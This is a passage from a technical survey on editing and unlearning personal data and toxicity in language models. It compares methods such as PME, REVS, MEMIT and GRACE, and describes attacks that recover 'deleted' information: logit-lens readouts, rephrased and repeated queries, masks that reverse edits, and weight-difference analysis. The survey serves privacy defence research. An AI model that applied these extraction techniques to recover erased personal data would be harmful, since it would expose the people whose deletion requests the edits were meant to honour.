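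Ruzzetti and colleagues tested PME on GPT-J and two smaller models trained on the Pile, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B. They collected 3,333 email addresses from the Enron emails, and 4,503 phone numbers and 4,550 URLs from web pages in the Pile. They included URLs because these can contain login or session details. They counted the attack as successful if the private string appeared in the next 100 tokens the model wrote.

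They compared PME with MEMIT, with GRACE, which attaches a memory to the model, and with DeMem, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to paraphrase instead of quoting. These are some of the leak counts.

| Model, data and length of prompt | Before | PME | MEMIT | GRACE | DeMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, emails, 50 tokens | 353 | 1 | 1 | 313 | 25 |
| GPT-J, emails, 200 tokens | 537 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 33 |
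| GPT-J, phone numbers, 200 tokens | 161 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-J, URLs, 50 tokens | 112 | 2 | 39 | 112 | 9 |
| GPT-J, URLs, 200 tokens | 168 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, URLs, 200 tokens | 75 | 16 | 11 | 5 | 56 |

GRACE works well when the attacker uses the exact 200-token prompt from the edit, but it barely helps when the attacker has only the last 50 tokens. PME works in both cases, though it leaves a fifth of the URLs in the smallest model.

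The result for MEMIT may be the most informative. MEMIT left 368 of GPT-J's 537 addresses leaking in the PAE experiment but none in this one, on the same model and against the same attack. The obvious difference is that MEMIT received the training passage here instead of a card. It still takes its key from the person's name, but the hidden states at the name carry information from the text before it, so the key differs from the one a card produces. Other settings may also have differed, but changing the text had a much larger effect than PAE's change to the formula, which lowered the count only from 368 to 325.

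When Ruzzetti and colleagues edited all three types of data in GPT-J at once, five leaks remained with PME and 20 with MEMIT. The paper reports 2,655 leaks before the edit, but its counts for the three prompt lengths add up to 2,179. The difference, 476, equals the count for emails with 100-token prompts, which the researchers probably added twice. Both totals count successful attacks, so they can include one person's address three times. Prompts containing only a name extracted 114 private strings before the edit, but none after it with PME and three with MEMIT, so an edit based on the long passage also worked against the short prompt.

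The edit raised GPT-J's perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 10.88 to 10.89, but raised it from 5.96 to 6.48 on one version of LAMBADA. Ruzzetti and colleagues also looked for something like the privacy seesaw. Depending on the length of the prompt, the edited model produced between 54 and 74 addresses, numbers or URLs that it had not produced before, none of them correct. But this test would miss most of what Wu, Dong and colleagues measured, because a number can become easier to guess without becoming the model's top prediction.

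### Finding out what to delete

PME needs the training data, which the company that trained a model has but someone who downloads an open-weight model usually does not. For the same reason, Ruzzetti and colleagues could test only models with public training data. *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning* (2026) tries to remove this limit by working from the model alone. It relies on defenders often knowing what type of data to remove, such as device identifiers, even when they don't have the original records. Its reported results come close to those of unlearning with the real training data.

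*Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that people who request a deletion can list the details they want gone but cannot see which ones the model memorised. A request might leave out a phone number that the model can recite and include a home address that it never learned. The phone number then stays in the model, and removing the home address may damage the model for no benefit. The paper proposes questioning the model first and turning the details it outputs into subject-relation-object triples.

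Some secrets have no recognisable format. An email might read "She's back from the clinic on Tuesday, please don't tell her team." It contains no name, address or number, but it could reveal an illness to a reader who can work out who "she" is. Ruzzetti and colleagues accept that PME cannot deal with secrets that depend on context like this, and they think no other editing method can either.

### REVS pushes private tokens down the list

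PAE and PME choose a replacement for the private string, whereas *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) only makes the string unlikely. The method uses the unembedding matrix, U, which turns the model's last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's output vector (its column of W) by U also gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens are those that the neuron promotes. REVS finds neurons that promote the private tokens and rewrites their output vectors so that these tokens rank much lower.

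Suppose Llama-3-8B has memorised the invented address quillon.varga@example.org and uses it to complete the prompt "Please send the forms to Quillon Varga at". The settings below are those Ashuach and colleagues used for email addresses in this model, but the ranks are made up.

1. REVS picks the two rarest tokens in the address, because an attacker needs the whole string. If the model splits the address into "quill", "on", ".", "varga", "@", "example" and ".org", the two might be "quill" and "varga". To edit "varga", REVS extends the prompt as far as "quillon."
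2. It multiplies each layer's MLP output by U to see where "varga" ranks. In layer 6 the token might rank 40,000th out of 128,256, so REVS leaves that layer alone. In layer 25 it might rank third. REVS edits the layers where the token ranks above roughly 750th.
3. In layer 25 it takes the 1,000 neurons that the prompt activates most strongly. Among these it picks the one whose output vector ranks "varga" highest.
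4. It multiplies that neuron's output vector by U, replaces the score for "varga" with −10, and converts the list of scores back into a vector. The conversion is only approximate, because a vector of a few thousand numbers cannot hold 128,256 independent scores. So REVS checks the result. If "varga" now ranks 60,000th in the neuron's list, REVS tries −13 and then −16.9, until the rank is within 5,000 places of 105,000th.
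5. It checks the layer's output again. If "varga" has dropped only from third to 90th, REVS edits the next neuron, up to a limit of 45 neurons in each layer. It then does the same in the other layers, and for "quill".

After the edit, the model writes something else at this point, which in the paper's samples was either a generic placeholder or a different address that looked real. Such an address could belong to another person. PAE and PME avoid this risk by using a dummy.

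Editing only two tokens also leaves the rest of the address unedited. In this example, both tokens come from the person's name, which the attacker already knows. If the attacker types the first half of the address and the edited model still gives "example.org", the attacker has the whole address.

### Testing REVS

Ashuach and colleagues searched 15,000 sentences from the Pile for strings that Llama-3-8B and GPT-J could reproduce. They found 205 email addresses and 203 URLs for Llama-3-8B, and 288 email addresses for GPT-J. They also had Claude 3 Sonnet write 200 sentences containing invented social security numbers, and fine-tuned both models to memorise them. In each trial they removed 50 addresses or URLs, or half of the social security numbers, and used the rest to check for side effects.

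The removal score depends on how far the two private tokens fall in the model's predictions. A token that ranks 40th after the edit scores 40 out of 100, and any token below the top 100 scores 100. The researchers keep the higher of the two scores, since an attacker needs both tokens. Specificity, the side-effect score, is the share of the other memorised strings that the model still reproduces exactly. It is a good measure of how narrow the edit is, but a high score also means that the model still leaks other people's data.

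The extraction tests assumed an attacker with white-box access to the model. The "logit lens" attack multiplies the hidden state at each layer by the unembedding matrix U and collects the highest- and lowest-ranked tokens, in case the private token is still among them. The delta attack collects the tokens whose scores change most from one layer to the next. The perturbation attack inserts random characters into the prompt and then applies the logit lens. Each attack is scored at the layer where the private string is easiest to find, and the resistance score is an average of the three attack scores.

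The baselines include MEMIT, adapted to make the private tokens less likely, and the capped fine-tuning method FT-L. Max-Entropy and Head-Projection are editing methods from Patil and colleagues. NPO-KL and RMU are unlearning methods that train the model by gradient descent. These are the results on Llama-3-8B, where higher scores are better.

| Method | Emails: removal | Specificity | Resistance | URLs: removal | Specificity | Resistance |
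|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVS | 59.7 | 65.7 | 72.0 | 78.2 | 30.9 | 82.8 |
| FT-L | 53.0 | 49.3 | 64.8 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 56.7 |
| MEMIT | 63.6 | 24.8 | 70.6 | 34.4 | 12.0 | 45.3 |
| Max-Entropy | 69.8 | 20.2 | 72.8 | 32.9 | 8.1 | 44.9 |
| Head-Projection | 64.3 | 20.4 | 70.3 | 26.3 | 7.3 | 37.8 |
| NPO-KL | 24.3 | 51.0 | 42.1 | 11.0 | 50.9 | 16.8 |
| RMU | 15.1 | 32.6 | 29.8 | 12.2 | 41.8 | 16.9 |

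MEMIT and the two methods from Patil and colleagues removed slightly more email addresses than REVS did, but they also stopped the model from reproducing at least three quarters of the addresses it was meant to keep. REVS best balances removing the targeted data with preserving the rest, though using it to remove 50 URLs still disrupted 69% of the others.

REVS did best on the social security numbers, scoring 98.9 for removal, 82.2 for specificity and 99.3 for resistance. MEMIT scored 30.7, 22.7 and 55.2. But the researchers had only just planted those numbers. Removing them also lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 47.8 to 44.2, perhaps because the edit made digit tokens less likely.

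REVS's lead over MEMIT was much smaller on GPT-J. For email addresses, REVS scored 97.2 on removal and 69.0 on specificity, while MEMIT scored 88.2 and 58.1. For social security numbers, both methods removed nearly everything, and MEMIT had better specificity (84.2 compared with 70.3). MEMIT's poor results on Llama may therefore be due as much to how well it suits that model as to the idea behind it.

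The resistance scores are inflated because the delta attack is weak. It finds little even in an unedited model, and Llama scored 91 out of 100 against it on emails before any edit. The logit lens, which lets an attacker look at every layer, reveals more. On GPT-J's email addresses, REVS scored 97.2 on the model's output but 81.1 under the logit lens, so some of the private tokens were still visible in intermediate layers.

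An independent test of REVS was less favourable. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* applied REVS to 634 passages of ordinary text that OLMo-7B had memorised. The model still reproduced 12.6% of the passages when it always chose the likeliest next token. Generating 21 outputs per prompt, with several ways of choosing tokens, recovered 32.0%. The paper proposes a rival method, OVE-MA, and did not tune REVS's settings for each model, but REVS still beat OVE-MA on the other three models in the study. PME's near-zero leak counts might also rise with repeated queries, since they come mostly from one output per prompt. Ruzzetti and colleagues found no significant difference when they changed how the model chose tokens, but they list repeated queries as future work.

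### Deletion requests that keep coming

A company that honours deletion requests will receive them for as long as the model is in use. Most 2026 work on repeated deletion concerns unlearning by gradient descent, and the results are discouraging. *FIT to Forget* (2026) found that a standard method did the model little harm after one deletion, but that the model deteriorated rapidly after 25 in a row.

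In tests reported in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), deletions made in sequence damaged the model more than equally effective deletions made separately. The paper attributes this to what it calls cascading degradation. Deletion requests often resemble each other, so earlier deletions have already weakened the model's memory of the data in a later request. Deleting that data at full strength then goes too far and damages other knowledge.

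Editing methods have had fewer tests of this kind. The most useful test, in the study of OLMo-7B, applied the same 100 deletions in three different orders without restoring the weights in between. REVS raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 16.6 to 18.7 on average, but 26% of the passages were still recoverable at the end. OVE-MA left only 3.7% recoverable, but its average perplexity rose from a tolerable 17.9 after 50 deletions to 69.5 after 100, so a test that stopped at 50 would have missed the damage. The final perplexity ranged from 18.1 to 124.2 depending on the order of the deletions.

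*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) reports that forgetting stayed stable over a sequence of edits to Llama-3-8B, but the sequence covered only five subjects. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) found that two earlier methods designed for sequences, including the one from the cascading degradation paper, failed to maintain both forgetting and general ability as requests accumulated. Its own method, which resembles AlphaEdit's, projects each new update away from directions that would interfere with earlier deletions.

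A developer can also collect requests and process them together. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on about ten sentences per person, all stating the same false birthday, email address or home address. They check that each false home address does not exist, so that the model does not give out a stranger's address. Across six open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, the true value never appeared in answers to direct or indirect questions. This held when they overwrote 500 birth dates at once, and scores on general tests, reported for three of the models, fell by at most three percentage points.

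Whiteout's results suggest that plain fine-tuning is a serious alternative to locate-then-edit methods, though Whiteout isn't one itself. There are three reasons for caution. The researchers had planted many of the email and home addresses in the models. The questions also asked about a named or described person, like the name-only prompts for GPT-J, which drew out far fewer addresses than the original passages did. And testing 500 edits in one batch doesn't show what would happen if the requests arrived one by one.

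Publishing an updated model after each batch of edits creates another privacy risk. According to *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026), an attacker who has the weights from before and after a locate-then-edit change can use the difference to identify whose data the developer edited.

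## Does an edit delete the information or only hide it?

When an edited model stops writing a phone number, the edit may have removed the number from the weights or only kept it from reaching the output. Someone who asks one ordinary question cannot tell which happened, but someone who rewords the question, asks it a hundred times or reads the hidden states of a downloaded model may be able to. Ashuach and colleagues found a hint of such hidden information when they tested REVS, as some private tokens that no longer appeared in GPT-J's output were still visible in its intermediate layers.

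### Twenty guesses instead of one

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, proposed a test for deletion in which an attacker runs some procedure on the edited model and collects B candidate answers. If the true answer is among them, the deletion has failed. Earlier work on extraction had usually counted an attack as successful only if it produced the right answer on the first try.

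They give three reasons for allowing more guesses. An attacker may be able to check each guess, like a thief trying passwords on an account. An attacker may not need to know which guess is right, since a harasser can write to all twenty possible email addresses. And the "attacker" may be the data's owner or a regulator, who already knows the answer and wants nobody else to be able to get it. Someone who asked a company to delete their work address is unlikely to be satisfied if a method can still reliably produce a list of ten addresses that includes it.

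The measure is the share of deleted facts that the attacker recovers:

AttackSuccess@B = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ], for i = 1 to N

N is the number of deleted facts, yᵢ is the true answer to question i, and Cᵢ is the attacker's set of B candidates. The term 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ] equals 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Suppose an editor deletes the home towns of four people, and the attacker gets three candidates for each. If the true town is on two of the four lists, AttackSuccess@3 is 50%. If the true town comes first on only one of the lists, AttackSuccess@1 is 25%.

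The formula doesn't account for lucky guesses. Twenty random guesses at a ten-digit phone number have a one in 500 million chance of including the right one, so a success almost certainly means a leak. But twenty sensible guesses at somebody's native language will often include the right one, even if the model remembers nothing about that person. Patil and colleagues tested general facts, which are closer to the second case, and their tables don't include a model that never knew the facts for comparison, so some of their successes may be good guesses.

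### What the attacks recovered

Patil and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-J, using 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE that the model already answered correctly with a single token. They deleted one fact at a time, and their standard edit used ROME to make the model answer "dummy". By the usual measures, the edit worked almost perfectly, and accuracy on randomly chosen other facts fell by only about half a percentage point.

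Two of their attacks need white-box access and use the logit lens to read each layer's token scores, as the later tests of REVS do. The first takes the four highest-scoring tokens from each of five layers, for 20 candidates in total. The second takes the two tokens whose probability rises most at each of ten layers, because a deleted answer often rises in rank in the middle layers and then drops before the last one. The third attack needs only black-box access. Another model writes four paraphrases of the question, and the attacker samples five answers to each.

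With 20 candidates, the white-box attacks recovered up to 38% of the "deleted" facts and the rephrasing attack recovered 29%. Even a single guess succeeded 18% of the time with the second attack. Allowing more than 20 candidates made little difference.

The result depended heavily on what the model was edited to do instead. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact facts recovered with 20 candidates after editing with ROME. The last column shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on facts closely related to the deleted one.

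| What the edit aims for | Top tokens in each layer | Sharpest rises between layers | Rephrased questions | Damage to related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 3.8 |
| Answer "I don't know" | 54.9 | 55.9 | 32.8 | 3.2 |
| Give a false answer | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| Make the true answer unlikely | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 8.7 |
| Same, with five paraphrases added | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 | 6.2 |
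| Keep the answer out of each layer's top tokens | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 6.4 |
| Flatten each layer's token scores | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 6.3 |

ROME was built to write a false answer over a true one, and here it left the true answer readable almost every time. On zsRE the rate was much lower, between 21% and 45%. PME's low leak counts are based on what the models write, so they don't rule out that the original addresses are still readable inside the models.

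MEMIT resisted the attacks less well than ROME. When MEMIT's target was "dummy", the white-box attacks recovered up to 73% of the CounterFact facts and 89% of the zsRE facts. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make it easier to attack. They also note that MEMIT's edits were weaker and did less damage, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

### Defences that edit the hidden states

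The last two rows of the table show the defences that Patil and colleagues designed against white-box attacks. Both apply the edit's objective to intermediate layers as well as the output. The more successful one, Max-Entropy, makes the token scores at each chosen layer as even as possible. It cut the white-box success rate from 38% to 2.4%. It also worked against the second attack, which it was not designed for. That attack still succeeded 20% of the time against a defence that only kept the answer out of the top tokens.

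Neither defence helped much against rephrasing. Including paraphrases in the edit blocked those exact paraphrases, but any other wording could still draw out the answer. A more forceful edit reduced the leak but lowered accuracy on related facts by 27.8 percentage points.

The 2.4% is also a best case. With MEMIT instead of ROME, the white-box attacks still recovered 34–39% of the CounterFact facts despite Max-Entropy. On GPT-2 XL with ROME, the defence held the first attack to 6%, but the second succeeded 41% of the time, no less often than with no white-box defence. On Llama-2-7B, the white-box figures were below 5%, but rephrased questions recovered 53% of the facts, and accuracy on related facts fell by 17 points. How well the defence works therefore depends on the model and the editing method, and it does not block rephrased questions, the one attack that needs no technical skill.

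### Why the old answer survives

GPT-J dates from 2021, but work on newer models has found similar results. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes "superficial editing", in which a model passes the standard tests of an edit but returns to its original answer when given a carefully constructed prompt. Its main example is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Most of the editing methods in the study scored well on the standard tests but remained vulnerable to these prompts. The paper attributes part of the problem to attention in the later layers, which carries information about the original answer to the position where the model chooses its next word.

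This fits what ROME does. In the one layer it edits, the new value replaces the old one. But other layers may hold the same fact, and attention can retrieve it from them. To change the model's answer, the edit only has to outweigh any such copies.

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured how an edit makes a model give the new answer. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edited raised the new answer's score by 4.55, compared with 0.13 for the original answer in the unedited model. Later attention layers then gave this signal much more weight, and the model assigned the false answer a probability of 0.87 on average. The unedited model had given the true answers only 0.045. The later MLP layers worked much as they had before the edit. In Llama 3.2, the signal at the edited layer was weaker, and the extra attention appeared several layers further on.

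If the original fact is still in the model, removing the edit's strong signal should bring it back. To test this, Holmov and colleagues trained a single "mask", a list of which weights in an edited matrix to set to zero, to restore the original answers. They trained it on 3,000 separate edits, then tested it on edits to 1,700 other facts.

| Method and model | Share of the layer's weights removed | Unseen edits reversed | Top answer same as before the edit |
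|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the model again prefers the original answer to the new one, which is a fairly easy test to pass. The last column shows results from a stricter and more convincing test. The mask is only a pattern of ones and zeros and was made without using these particular facts, so the right answers very likely came from the model itself. For MEMIT, the mask covered just one of the edited layers.

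This evidence has limits. The training and test facts shared the same ten types of relation, such as a person's profession, so the mask might work less well on unfamiliar types. The edits all replaced one fact with another, and edits that teach the model to refuse may work differently. Holmov and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit or methods such as REVS that target private tokens directly. But plain ROME and MEMIT edits are better described as hiding information than deleting it.

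*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that we should have expected this. Adversarial attacks and edits both look for the smallest change that forces a chosen output from a model. Attacks succeed by exploiting shortcuts that have nothing to do with meaning, and a method that rewards small, precise changes encourages edits to do the same. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that edited models keep information in their weights much as models do after unlearning by gradient descent, so the problem isn't limited to editing.

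### How much of a leak is guesswork?

The most thorough study of repeated guessing concerns those gradient-based methods. Most tests of unlearning always take the model's most likely next token, so each question has one answer, but chatbots usually choose at random among the likely tokens. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 200 answers to each question. They used these to estimate leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing answer among k answers. When each answer scores either 1 or 0, this is the same idea as AttackSuccess@B with the simplest possible attack, asking the same question again.

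One of their tests used TOFU, a set of questions about invented writers. They trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on all the writers, then made it unlearn some of them. An answer scored 1 if a reader would infer the true answer from it. Some of the results with the least restricted sampling follow.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
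| Retrained without the writers | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| LoUK | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| RULE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

LoUK looks excellent after one answer but poor after 128, partly because the first revealing token is the hardest to get. Once the model happens to produce that token, it tends to produce the rest of the secret with high confidence.

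The second row shows that a correct answer among many doesn't prove a model still holds the information. The retrained model had never seen the writers in question, yet for 62% of the questions at least one of its 128 answers was correct. It was guessing, and the questions made guessing easy. In another test, the retrained model had to give the new number of a Polish bus, route 666 to Hel, and one of its 64 answers was 669, which is correct.

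By this measure, BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak slightly less than a model retrained without the information, which has nothing to leak. A fair test of deletion would therefore compare the edited model with a retrained one, allowing the same number of guesses for each. Reisizadeh and colleagues report the retrained model's scores but still describe almost every method as leaking information.

RULE, the paper's own method, samples answers from the model after each round of unlearning, finds those that reveal the secret and adds them to the material to unlearn. Its score of 0.04 is far below that of the retrained model, so RULE must be steering the model away from the truth. That is safe enough for a phone number, but when only a few answers are plausible, an attacker might notice which one the model never gives.

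Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that it barely rose with the number of answers when the model could choose only from the few most likely tokens. A provider can impose this limit, but someone running a downloaded model chooses their own settings. None of the studies discussed here includes the same experiment for ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, but Patil and colleagues' rephrasing attack, which used five samples per question, suggests that edited models would also be vulnerable.

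### Editing a model to say "I don't know"

Some researchers aim only for a model that reliably declines to answer. Li and colleagues used editing methods to replace unwanted answers with a refusal, and compared them with four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent (GA) trains the model away from the unwanted answers. Gradient difference (GD) and KL minimisation (KL) do the same but also train it to retain other material. The fourth, which the paper calls DPO, trains it to prefer answering "I don't know".

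They tested pretrained knowledge by deleting 40 general facts that the models had learned in their original training, and fine-tuned knowledge by teaching the models the details of invented contracts and then deleting 20. The score is the percentage of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. In each cell of the table, the first number is the score for the deleted facts, which should be low, and the second is the score for the facts to keep, which should be high. Before any deletion, Llama 2 scored 82% and Mistral 86% on the general facts, and both scored 100% on the contracts.

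| Method | Llama 2, pretrained | Mistral, pretrained | Llama 2, fine-tuned | Mistral, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 16 / 69 | 27 / 76 |
| GD | 30 / 62 | 0 / 52 | 25 / 80 | 22 / 76 |
| KL | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 82 / 98 | 8 / 34 |
| DPO | 36 / 45 | 3 / 43 | 18 / 86 | 0 / 6 |
| ROME | 1 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 2 |
| MEMIT | 2 / 1 | – | 0 / 0 | – |
| GRACE | 65 / 82 | 93 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
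| WISE | 28 / 76 | 5 / 13 | 68 / 94 | 5 / 36 |
| AlphaEdit | 8 / 69 | 26 / 66 | 5 / 25 | 5 / 12 |

ROME and MEMIT severely damaged the models, and GRACE deleted little or nothing. AlphaEdit did best on Llama 2's general facts. On Mistral's pretrained knowledge, the unlearning method GD removed everything it was meant to and kept 52% of the rest, which doesn't support Li and colleagues' claim that WISE and AlphaEdit beat every unlearning method on pretrained knowledge. On the contracts, the best unlearning method beat the best editing method with both models. On the newer Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit still left 52% of the words in the answers it was meant to delete, and WISE left 37%.

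The comparison has biases. GD and KL had examples of the material to keep, but the editing methods did not. To save computing time, the researchers also estimated the keys already in use for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from only 1,000 samples, which may have increased the damage.

One of two adjustments that helped was "query merging", which works because many deleted questions can share one refusal. The editor joins five questions into a single prompt and edits the model to refuse it, so 80 deletions need only 16 edits. Li and colleagues combined the two scores into one, on which 2 is perfect and 1 means the model is useless or has forgotten nothing. With 80 facts to delete, merging raised ROME's score from about 1.0 to 1.62 and MEMIT's to 1.63. AlphaEdit scored 1.64 without it, and GD scored 1.60.

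Using a stock refusal as the edit's target can make the model's answers vague or odd, and one edited model answered with times of day. In "self-improvement", the researchers first ask the unedited model to write a refusal that fits each question, such as "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter," and then use that as the target. Twenty volunteers found the resulting answers more relevant to the questions. They also found that self-improvement made AlphaEdit's answers more trustworthy and WISE's slightly less so.

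Tailored refusals also made the edits more robust to rephrased questions. Without them, 8% of the deleted answers came back with AlphaEdit and 28% with WISE, and rewording the questions raised those shares to 14% and 46%.

### Does a reliable refusal count as removal?

The evidence suggests that teaching a model to refuse is a poor way to delete information, even though a refusal is a good answer for the user. In Patil and colleagues' experiments, editing GPT-J to say "I don't know" left the true answer readable in the hidden states 55–56% of the time, compared with 37–38% when the model was edited to say the meaningless "dummy". This may be because a refusal suits almost any question, so an edit can produce it without disturbing how the model works out the answer.

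Li and colleagues did not examine hidden states, but they measured how many of the correct tokens were among the model's 100 most likely choices, which can reveal some information missing from its written answers. After AlphaEdit removed the contracts from Mistral, the model wrote only 5% of the words in the deleted answers, but 47% of the correct tokens were still in the top 100. For the contracts it was supposed to remember, the figure was 55%. Common words account for some of this, but the gap between 47% and 55% is surprisingly small for information the model has supposedly lost.

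*Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results from the same approach. It also used WISE and GRACE to write refusals into models, but for TOFU's invented writers. It measured the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers and to reworded true ones. A higher ratio means more forgetting. On Llama 3, GRACE left the ratio unchanged at 0.42, and WISE raised it only to 0.43.

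The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement with Li and colleagues. Once a refusal becomes the most likely answer, the model stops writing the true one, so the edit passes a test based on the model's written answers. The truth ratio leaves out the refusal and compares the true answer with the alternatives, and the model apparently still ranks the true answer higher.

A further difficulty arises when a developer wants to correct some facts and remove others at the same time. Editing lowers the model's error on the new answers, while unlearning by gradient ascent raises its error on the old ones. If a developer wants a model to learn about new COVID-19 treatments and forget false claims about them, the two sets of text are very similar, so training on one largely undoes training on the other. If the texts were identical, the two gradients would point in exactly opposite directions.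 Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradients must conflict whenever the texts are similar enough, and they found conflicts in most training steps on the TOFU benchmark.

Its solution, LOKA, is a codebook of memories. Each memory begins as a copy of one MLP matrix from the model, and LOKA trains it on a cluster of related facts. Where the gradients for corrections and deletions conflict too often, LOKA trains a separate memory for each. A small text classifier checks whether each question concerns anything in the codebook. If so, LOKA swaps the closest memory into the model. Otherwise, the original model answers.

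On Llama 3, LOKA raised the truth ratio from 0.42 to 0.80, while the best competing method reached 0.47. Its corrections also carried over to reworded questions, where it scored 0.75 and GRACE scored 0.35, no better than the unedited model. The paper's other measure of forgetting, an attack that predicts whether a text was in the training data, is harder to interpret. A score of 0.5 is chance, and the paper treats LOKA's 0.24 as better than the original model's 0.53. But a score that far below chance is also informative, because an attacker who reversed the attack's predictions would score 0.76.

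LOKA deletes nothing, however good its answers are. As with GRACE and WISE, someone with the files can recover the old information by detaching the memory, and it also comes back whenever the classifier misjudges a question. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a method called IKE, which changes no weights at all. IKE puts examples of the desired answers into the prompt, so the old information stays hidden only as long as someone keeps adding them.

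### What the law means by erasure

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw their consent or when the organisation had no lawful basis for using the data. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. The article doesn't define erasure. This causes little trouble with a customer database, where a record is either there or not, but a language model has no single entry that holds a person's address.

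Patil and colleagues called the idea of deletion "underdefined" for language models. They doubted that training a model to withhold an answer would satisfy privacy law, because the model would still contain the information. The same doubt applies to an edit that only produces a refusal.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed the related question of when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. An anonymous model would itself fall outside the GDPR. The Board rejected the view that such models are always anonymous. A model qualifies only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means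 that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

This standard resembles Patil and colleagues' test, since direct extraction corresponds to their white-box attacks and queries to their black-box attack, but it doesn't specify how many guesses an attacker gets or what success rate is acceptable. Reading the top tokens at each layer takes a few lines of code, so it would probably count as a means that someone is reasonably likely to use against an open-weight model, but training a mask on 3,000 practice edits might not count. Keeping the weights secret helps against outsiders, but the Board's test also includes the developer, who still has the weights.

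The opinion concerns whether a whole model is anonymous, but a person who invokes Article 17 wants one item removed. A company might satisfy that request even though the model still contains other people's data, or it might fail because a rephrased question still retrieves the item. The Board's opinions guide regulators but do not bind the courts.

A later judgment may make the answer depend on who holds the model. In September 2025, in a case about a bank resolution, the EU's Court of Justice held that data stripped of names is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. It depends partly on whether the holder can realistically identify the person. By analogy, the same edited weights might count as personal data for a company that can extract an address from them but not for a customer who cannot. It is unsettled whether courts will accept that analogy and whether a refusal can ever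 amount to erasure. An edit also leaves the original web page in the training data and the old weights in the company's backups, and an erasure request may well cover both.

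## How does editing weights make a model's language less toxic?

Toxic language, which here means abusive or hateful text, has no fixed wording, so an editor can't check for a single string as they can with a phone number. Researchers have therefore looked for something that toxic sentences share inside the model, such as a group of neurons or a direction in the hidden states, and tried to weaken it. A model that never writes abuse may still explain how to counterfeit money, a separate problem that DINM addresses.

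### Measuring toxicity

Most of these studies use RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for a model to continue. They usually use its "challenge" subset, about 1,200 openings that tend to draw extremely toxic text from language models. The model writes the next 10 or 20 tokens, and a classifier such as Perspective API or Detoxify scores them. Perspective API is an online tool that grades overall toxicity and particular kinds, such as threats and profanity. Detoxify is a BERT model trained to estimate how likely a text is to be toxic. Some papers report the average score, and others report the share of texts that score above 0.5.

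A model can also get a better toxicity score by writing nonsense, which researchers call pseudo-detoxification. So they also check perplexity, usually on Wikipedia text, though this doesn't show whether the model's own continuations make sense. Some studies add F1, which measures how many words the model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence shares with the actual text. For larger models, researchers also run general tests of reading comprehension, common sense and school science.

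### Neurons that promote groups of words

The idea of editing toxicity in the MLP layers grew out of work by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. An MLP layer's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

Wk = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + …

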